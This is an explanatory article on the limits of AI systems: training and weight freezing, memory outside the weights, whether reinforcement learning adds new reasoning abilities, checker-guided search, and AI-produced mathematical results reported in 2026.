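# Limits of current AI systems: new insight, open-ended work and learning after deployment

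## How language models are trained, frozen and put to work

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a question, a contract or some unfinished code and produces what is likely to come next, a word or part of a word at a time. AI assistants from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on these models. Developers train a model for weeks or months, then test and release it. After release, the model stays as it was when training ended, however many people use it, until the developer releases a new version.

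Critics argue that this arrangement and the training before it cause three weaknesses: language models have few new ideas, become unreliable on long jobs with vague goals, and fail to retain what they learn after deployment. How far each criticism still holds in late 2026 depends partly on how the models work.

### Training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, written for lay readers, describes a snapshot of the weights as capturing what the model has learned. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which has about 379 billion weights in a 758-gigabyte file. The team published its data, code and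 intermediate versions as well as the finished weights, so its account is a useful guide to stages that most developers keep private.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer collects a vast body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, give the quantity that training tries to make small:

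L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the passage "the capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. The K2 Team trained its largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The formula doesn't measure whether text is true or useful. The model learns grammar and facts because they help it predict the next token. The result is a base model, which can complete a passage but is poor at following instructions.

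Before training the model to follow instructions, the K2 Team continued the same kind of training on about 1.9 trillion carefully chosen tokens. During this stage, it also increased the maximum passage length the model could handle from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.

Fine-tuning on examples uses nearly the same arithmetic as pretraining, but on different data. The developer assembles instructions paired with good responses, and training raises the probability of each response given its instruction. Many developers add preference training, which takes a better and a worse answer to the same request and pushes the model towards the better one.

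In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model has no answer to copy. It attempts a problem, and a program checks the attempt against a known solution in mathematics, say, or a suite of tests in coding. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, writes the goal as maximising the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where x is the problem, y the attempt, and r is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. The second term is a penalty for drift: it measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how much that movement costs.

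A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model make several attempts at one problem and compares them with each other. Researchers call this kind of training on-policy because the model learns from its own recent output, not from text that others wrote. If passing attempts get a reward of 1, failing ones get 0, and two of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25. In the simplest version, each passing attempt then scores +0.75 and each failing one −0.25, and training makes the passing ones more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the attempts don't change the weights, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the exploration inefficiency problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes and a program that checks its attempts. No such program exists for judging whether a business plan is good.

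The order of these stages varies. For *Olmo 3*, another fully open release, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on examples, then on preferences, and then used reinforcement learning. The K2 Team started with reinforcement learning on five separate copies of its largest model, including one for search and one for tool use. It then merged the copies and fine-tuned the result on demonstrations to fix its remaining weaknesses.

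Pretraining takes most of the time needed to produce a model. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues counted about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster with 1,024 high-end graphics processors. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days, and everything after took about 9. They estimated the cost at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per processor-hour, for a model far smaller than the K2 Team's largest.

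### The freeze

After training, the weights stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the usual life of a model as a linear sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers do improve their models afterwards, for example by collecting user feedback, fine-tuning a new version, testing it and replacing the old one. But a conversation with the deployed model doesn't change its weights, even if the user tells it that it did well.

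Developers freeze a model's weights for several reasons. One is that training on new material can wipe out old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Freezing is customary but not technically necessary. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes an experiment in which an openly available model edited some of its own weights. The experiment has not yet been independently replicated.

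### A correction on Monday

An employee in a small company's accounts office might ask an AI assistant on Monday for a summary of the first quarter. The assistant starts the quarter in January, so she tells it that the company's financial year begins in April. It redoes the summary and gets every later date right. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks for the second quarter, and the assistant counts from January again.

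Monday went well because the correction was in the model's context window, the text that a model can take in at once. The window holds the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. The model computes each new token from all of this, so a correction in the window can influence every token that follows. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this in-context learning and measured it on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the window and 71.2% with a larger set of examples. The weights were the same in all three conditions. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns something new from the window or recognises a pattern that it met in training, but the difference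 hardly matters to the accounts office. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, and the window of the K2 Team's largest model is about 250 times as long.

On Tuesday the context window no longer contained Monday's conversation. The correction had existed only as text in that conversation and had never changed the model's weights. The same thing happens in commercial products. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding assistant, Claude Code, that every session begins with a fresh context window.

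The harness, the software around the model, determines whether anything is kept until Tuesday. It assembles the context and calls the model. If the output is a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a calculation, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A model that acts over many steps in such a loop is an agent. The accounts assistant becomes one when it opens the ledger itself, totals the columns and saves a spreadsheet. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps the harness separate from the sandbox, where code runs, and from the session, a complete log of events that can be much longer than the context window. When the work outgrows the window, a harness may use compaction, which replaces the long context with a summary. According to the post, it is hard to know in advance which details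 later steps will need. If the summary leaves out the remark about April, the assistant can lose the correction before Monday is over.

The correction will carry over to Tuesday only if the user or Claude writes it down. Claude Code allows both. The user can put standing instructions in a file, which Anthropic recommends when she is retyping a correction from the last session. Claude can also save its own notes, including corrections. At the start of each conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to these notes, whichever limit comes first, and Claude opens the detailed notes when it needs them. Anthropic's *Memory tool* for developers works similarly, with files that last between sessions and are loaded into the context on demand.

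All this is external memory, and it can fail. Perhaps nobody saved the note about April, or the note sits beyond the part that the harness loads. The model may also have the note in its context and still start the year in January. Anthropic describes such files as context that Claude tries to follow, but does not guarantee that it will. Transformer compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body.

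A harness also has to suit its model. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled, so they built context resets into the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets became useless. An agent's test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

### A notation for learning

The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark for agents that work through linked assignments, offers a compact way to write down what changes when a system learns. The learner has weights θ and an outside state s, which covers notes, saved skills and whatever else the harness retains. Experience e arrives, and an update rule U turns the old pair into a new one:

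(θ, s) → U(θ, s, e)

In a deployed frozen model, U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′). The weights θ stay the same, and only the outside state s can change. In the accounts office example, e is Monday's conversation. If the harness saves "financial year starts in April", then s′ contains one more line than s. If it saves nothing, s′ equals s, and on Tuesday the assistant starts without Monday's correction. A developer who fine-tuned the model on the conversation would change θ instead.

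People disagree about whether a change in s counts as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes in the weights and concludes that a deployed model cannot learn from its mistakes. The CLE Team counts changes in either s or the weights as continual learning, provided that later work improves and useful earlier abilities survive. The broader usage is more practical, because an employer needs the assistant to get the quarters right, wherever the information is stored. It leaves open whether notes can do everything that a change in the weights could.

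### The three limits

The limit on new insight is about producing ideas that are new to a field and also correct or useful. Novelty alone is easy to produce, since a random string of words is novel. A system would have overcome this limit if it regularly came up with the decisive idea behind results that specialists accepted as new and important. It would have to do this both in subjects where a program can check the answer and in subjects where none can. Insight also includes choosing a question worth asking, so a system that only solved problems people gave it would have only partly overcome the limit.

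In long, loosely specified work, the limit is reliability. A task is open-ended when its goal, its steps or its standard of success is not fully fixed in advance. "Port this program to another language until all the tests pass" may take weeks, but its end point is exact. "Find out why our margins fell and suggest what to do" is open-ended even if it takes an afternoon. To overcome the limit, an AI system would have to complete jobs lasting several weeks about as often as a competent employee given the same sort of brief, without a person stepping in to rescue the work.

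The useful measure of learning after deployment is the gain, which is a system's score on a problem with its accumulated experience minus its score on the same problem without it. For example, an office could give the May accounts both to an assistant that has worked there for three months and to a fresh copy of it, then compare their scores. A system would have overcome the limit if the gain were clearly positive, kept growing over months instead of levelling off after the first few notes, and carried over to tasks that differ from the earlier ones, all without a loss of older abilities. A very capable system can have a gain of zero, with scores that are high on the first day and no higher a year later.

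At the end of 2026, AI systems seem least limited in producing new insight in mathematics, where they have claimed or proved major results since September. They have become better at long, loosely specified work but are still unreliable at it. In the CLE Team's October test, where assignments build on earlier ones, the best system passed 47.7% of the assignments.

The three limits may be connected. Someone who has spent half a year in the accounts office knows which supplier's invoices tend to be wrong, which helps her notice an anomaly that others miss. She also knows what the director means by "a quick overview", so she can act on a vague request. If such expertise feeds both insight and long work, a system that cannot accumulate it is at a disadvantage in both. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly argued that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck on the way to general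 intelligence. The CLE Team builds a similar idea into its five-tier ranking of abilities, where each tier requires all the ones below it and the top two are designing research and choosing research problems. But the team assumes this order and did not derive it from an experiment, so the connection remains a hypothesis.

The argument that poor retention holds models back is more convincing for long work than for insight. Long projects do not fit into one context window. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic's engineers describe agents for which "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Such an agent needs some form of retention to continue its work. For insight, the record of 2026 is partly evidence against the argument, because progress in mathematics ran far ahead of progress in retention. Mathematics may be a special case, since much of the necessary expertise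 is already in the training text and programs can check proofs. A direct test would take two identical frozen models, give only one of them several months of retained work in a field, and set both the same research questions.

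## How training shapes the new ideas a model can produce

A model can produce an idea that is new to it but already known to others. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden calls this psychological creativity, because the idea is new to the girl even though Shakespeare had it first. She calls an idea historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Solving an open problem in mathematics is evidence of historical creativity. Most experiments on training test for psychological creativity, by checking whether a model can now do something it could not do before.

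Boden also describes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style of thought, as when a driver with a map turns down a road she has never taken. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so people can think thoughts that the old rules excluded. For example, mathematicians who dropped Euclid's rule about parallel lines could ask how far the angles of a triangle fall short of 180 degrees, which they never do in Euclid's geometry.

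*On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) argued that a model trained to reproduce a given body of text could manage combinational or exploratory creativity at most. Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) had argued that AI can model all three forms, including transformational creativity. Both papers argued from principle. Researchers have since run experiments on the narrower question of whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more often.

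### Why rewards may only concentrate existing ability

When reinforcement learning compares attempts within a group, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail every attempt in about 85% of groups. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that figure rises to more than 99.9%. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model therefore learns least from the problems that would extend its abilities most.

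To find out whether training has extended a model's reach, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, and it can be averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving problem A in one attempt, and the same chance for problem B. Its average pass@1 is 2%, and its average pass@200 is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 has risen to 45%, but average pass@200 has fallen to 50% because extra attempts no longer help with B.

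The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but the base model will solve more problems for anyone who can make 35 or more attempts and tell which of them is right. Training on one problem can make a model lose the ability to solve another, even one that never produced a reward during training, because both depend on the same weights. Training strengthens an approach that works on the first problem, and that approach may be wrong for the second.

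### The evidence that training stays within the base model's reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in sizes from 7 to 32 billion weights, along with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested these models on six problem sets, ranging from school word problems to AIME, an American competition. They ran similar comparisons on coding and on questions about images, though the starting models for those had already had some fine-tuning.

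With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell.

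With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trend was the same in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled ones the base model already tended to write. This evidence is weaker because the check covered only two AIME problems.

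In distillation, a model trains on worked solutions from a stronger one. Unlike reinforcement learning, this raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can bring in new patterns of reasoning, whereas the reinforcement learning of the time remained bounded by the base model.

### The replies

Liu and colleagues reported a counterexample in 2025. Their project, ProRL, ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and took measures to keep the model exploring. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), this extended what the model could do on tasks where the base model was poor, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

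*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then compared ProRL's models with their base model question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question in some tests. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the base model did not, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model answered 96% of questions with one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, the first ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. ProRL therefore extended the range of questions the model could solve, but only slightly, and the losses were larger.

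Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that researchers usually judge by eye whether two pass@k curves cross, although the points on a curve come from the same attempts and are far from independent. He retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one met his standard for a real crossover, and only narrowly. None did after he corrected for testing nine at once. Base models also tend to write longer answers, so a length limit cuts off more of them, and cut-off answers count as wrong. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's answers and 12.2% of its trained version's. That pair showed no crossover at this limit but a statistically sound one at 32,000 tokens.

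Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems that one of the models had not trained on and set the longer limit. Two models with 1.5 billion weights did fall behind their base model, at some point between roughly 10 and 60 attempts per problem. There was no good evidence of a loss in two models with 7 billion weights. One of these, Skywork-OR1, also appears in Wu and colleagues' tests, where it lost the ability to solve 86 questions and gained the ability to solve 26. The results may be compatible, because Yang gave each model 128 attempts per problem on this set and Wu and colleagues gave them thousands.

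In his most informative result, two AIME problems behaved almost exactly like A and B. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across his models, performance on hard problems improved on average, and the loss at high k came from a 2–3% minority of problems the base model had solved. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. On most of them, it still failed when given the opening of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which tested one model family on two sets of mathematics problems, similarly concludes that training helps when a model's most common answer is already right and can do harm when the right answer is rare.

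In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can gain new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls. They tracked problems that a model had failed 256 times before training. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Each failure received a reward of −1, so a group of eight failures could still push the model away from its wrong answers.

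The clearest case of a new ability comes from Sun and colleagues, who wrote puzzles in a programming notation they had invented, so that the puzzles could not have appeared in any model's training data. The player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of these puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights solved nothing in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and the model began to produce complete solutions, though very rarely. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

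The partial credit gave the model something to learn from when all its attempts would otherwise have scored zero. Cai and colleagues provided that signal through worked examples from a teacher, choosing 20 problems per round near the edge of what the model could solve. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. Some of that gain may come from distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand the range of problems a model can solve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled everything its models saw from the start of pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the problems were slightly harder than the pretraining material, but did not raise it when they were already familiar or far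 out of range.

Experiments on combining skills have produced more sharply conflicting results. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models practised chains of three operations, and reinforcement learning then helped far more on unseen chains than on familiar ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic and likewise found that a model reused parts of its solutions in arrangements it had not practised. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning lengthened chains only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill.

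Models struggle most with problems that need a different strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics test built on Boden's three forms of creativity, accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings after reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulations of bouncing balls. Models coped with harder versions and recombined skills, but failed when special starting conditions called for an unfamiliar approach. These tests are much easier than transformational creativity in Boden's sense, because whoever sets the problem already knows the strategy.

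Part of the remaining dispute is over how much standard training loses. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. If so, Yang's 7-billion-weight models suggest that the loss can be too small to detect within 128 attempts. These experiments used openly available models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't settle what happens in the largest commercial models, and outsiders generally can't test the base versions of those.

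There is also disagreement about what counts as new. Wu and colleagues note that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so no solution is strictly missing from the base model. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.0001 to 0.01. Pass@256 then rises from about 2.5% to 92%. This is concentration if a model's reach includes anything it could ever write, but a new ability if reach means what it can solve in 256 attempts. For practical purposes, a fixed budget of attempts seems the better standard, because the first definition would put every theorem short enough for the model to write within the base model's reach.

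### Loss of variety

Training can also narrow the range of a model's answers to problems it still solves. Suppose a model has two correct approaches to a problem and uses the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 10%. In eight attempts, the first will succeed about 2.4 times on average and the second 0.8 times, so training rewards the first three times as often. The first approach then becomes even more common and gradually displaces the second.

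Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on the same mathematics problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average single-attempt success rate (pass@1) on two difficult test sets barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Meanwhile, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, because most of the later updates made the model more predictable on problems it could already solve.

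Making a trained model's output more random during use doesn't fully reverse this loss. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, until the trained model's output was as unpredictable as the base model's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each problem (high k). Wu and colleagues found that some trained models became less predictable from one token to the next while their final answers became more alike, which may help explain this result.

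In these experiments, fine-tuning on examples did not narrow what a model could produce the way reinforcement learning did. Wu and colleagues trained one base model both ways on the same data. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning version scored higher with one attempt, 40.81% to 36.03%, but the version fine-tuned on examples scored higher with 256 attempts, 66.91% to 55.15%. In Yang's own training runs, four models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind their base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a model fine-tuned on examples stayed ahead throughout. The narrowing therefore comes from rewarding a model for its own most frequent successes, not from fine-tuning in general. Chen and colleagues note that researchers had long seen reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, reduce variety as well.

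### Search with a checker

A model that is usually wrong can still produce something new and useful, but only if someone can recognise its rare correct answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do this. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, relies on such automatic checking. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system with two main parts, a language model that generates programs and an evaluator that scores them.

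Suppose a mathematician wants to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. She describes the problem in ordinary language, writes a simple program that produces some valid arrangement, and supplies an evaluator that rejects overlapping circles and adds up the radii. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Propose: the language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes a changed version.
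2. Test: the evaluator runs the new program and scores the arrangement it produces.
3. Keep: the system adds the program to its collection if it is valid and ranks near the top.
4. Vary: the system picks different programs as the next starting points, so that an early favourite doesn't take over.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives more detail on that last step. AlphaEvolve can develop several separate populations, called islands, or keep good programs of varying length and complexity. Both methods work against the narrowing that reinforcement learning causes, and leave the model's weights unchanged. Whatever the search discovers is stored in the collection of programs.

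A system that keeps partial progress needs far fewer attempts. Suppose a record arrangement needs five changes to the program, each of which improves the score by itself and turns up once in 100 proposals. A model that had to make all five at once would succeed about once in 10 billion attempts. If the system keeps each improvement and builds on it, it needs about 500 proposals. Real problems are harder because some changes help only in combination, which is one reason to keep a few mediocre programs as well.

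The value of generating many proposals depends on how accurately they are checked. Suppose a model makes 10,000 proposals and one in 1,000 is a real improvement. Without an automatic checker, a person would have to read all 10,000. A perfect checker would accept about ten and reject the rest. A checker that also accepted 1% of the failures would pass about 100 of them, so more than nine in ten accepted proposals would be failures. In an evolutionary search, later proposals would then build on those failures.

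Much of the intellectual work is writing the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. Boden had seen the same difficulty in early programs that evolved pictures. Changing the pictures was easy, but nobody could state aesthetic values precisely enough for a program to apply them, so a person picked the best pictures in each generation. AlphaEvolve makes the selection itself when the user can express what is good as a score. By Boden's definitions, what AlphaEvolve does is mostly exploratory creativity. Its results can be new to the world, but a person has chosen the question and the rules for judging answers.

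The approach doesn't depend on one company's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Research ideas, where no checker exists

No program can tell whether a proposed research project is a good one, so researchers usually rely on expert opinion. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language, to write and review ideas. The AI system looked up published papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Then 79 reviewers scored 49 human ideas and 49 AI ideas without knowing which were which. The AI ideas scored higher for novelty, 5.64 against 4.84, and slightly lower for feasibility,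 though the difference in feasibility was not statistically significant.

An idea that sounds original may still be a bad one. In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, and expert reviewers judged the finished projects blind. The AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ones on every measure that reviewers had scored at both stages. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which uses both studies as examples of how research develops, lists the average changes:

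| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers who read only the written proposals had to guess at the results, and they expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones, 6.00 against 4.83. Reviewers who read the finished projects scored the AI ideas lower, 4.13 against 4.78. This second gap was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, only that the AI ideas had looked better on paper than they turned out to be. The lesson about judging ideas before they are tested probably still holds, but the scores are dated because they describe a system from 2024.

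Later work has tried to train the judgement into the model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) presents a model trained to read a published paper and propose follow-up research. In one case study, which starts from *The Invisible Leash*, the model before training proposed deliberately making a base model's answers more varied, even if that meant more errors, so that reinforcement learning would have a wider range to work from. Three language models judged the ideas in these case studies. Like the reviewers in 2024, they saw only the written proposals, so their verdicts don't show whether the ideas would work in practice.

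## What AI systems have discovered in mathematics and science

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to test whether AI systems have new ideas, because people can check a proof step by step, often by computer. Reviewers of a research proposal have to guess whether the idea will work. There were many cases to test in mathematics in 2026.

According to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*, AI systems contributed substantially to dozens of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in the year to September. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. In August, Anthropic published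 a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. Its model Claude found the theorem during a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that two of its own mathematicians examined the work. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* calls the theorem significant progress on a related problem but no progress on the hypothesis itself.

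### Navier–Stokes, 8 September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers use them every day, but mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer, as it does for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found such a breakdown. OpenAI says about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. The resulting paper is 166 pages long. OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Few mathematicians think the result is wrong.

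Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem with AI tools. On 20 November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems in total, according to Hindustan Times. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release four days later, and The Indian Express reported OpenAI's own counts after the first corrections. Their figures are:

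| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI claims to have solved fully | 63% of 372 |
| Problems solved only in special cases | 27% of 372 |
| Main results with a complete Lean proof | 300 of 719 (42%) |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 of 722 |
| Proofs that needed repair | 14 |
| Results that rest on a counterexample | 78 of 372 (21%) |

Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in advanced mathematics. All three withdrawals came from a sign error in one manuscript, which invalidated a construction that the other two used. Other papers in the release also depend on each other. One claims to settle whether an algorithm could tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

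The release also included a 199-page paper on the zeta function. The zeros of this function determine how evenly the primes are spread, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below x can therefore differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, this limit is about 10^14, while the Riemann hypothesis would lower it to about 10^8. The paper's proof was checked in Lean, and an outsider has repeated the check.

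The 372 problems are 9.3% of the 4,000 or so that OpenAI posed. The rate drops to about 5.9% if only claimed full solutions count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a lower rate with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra solved two of the 68 open problems (2.9%) in Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. The two tests used different models and problems, and luck could account for much of the gap. A system with a true success rate of 5.9% would solve two or fewer out of 68 problems about 23% of the time.

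### The announcements of 26 October

Three more results followed on 26 October. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the dimension of sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. OpenAI's model proved a stronger statement, the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It holds, roughly, that a wave can focus sharply for an instant but is much less concentrated on average over time. If true in every dimension, it implies the Kakeya conjecture. The Chinese outlet 爱范儿 reported in *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) that OpenAI dates the proof to 18 October. The company published the text as the model wrote it and left mathematicians to explain it themselves.

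Another result was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. With n variables in total, trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis holds that the time any algorithm needs in the worst case must also grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's model produced an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Impagliazzo and Paturi are among the reviewers. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya*, the reviewers asked OpenAI to publish the text and the Lean proof immediately so that anyone could examine them.

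Anthropic announced its own disproof on the same day. Voss (2026) writes in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only with more than 10^10000 variables, so it has no practical use for now. Impagliazzo and Paturi were still reviewing OpenAI's result at the start of November.

The remaining result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics and is the subject of another Millennium problem. Solving the problem requires proving that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that OpenAI gave its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who declared themselves satisfied on 10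 November.

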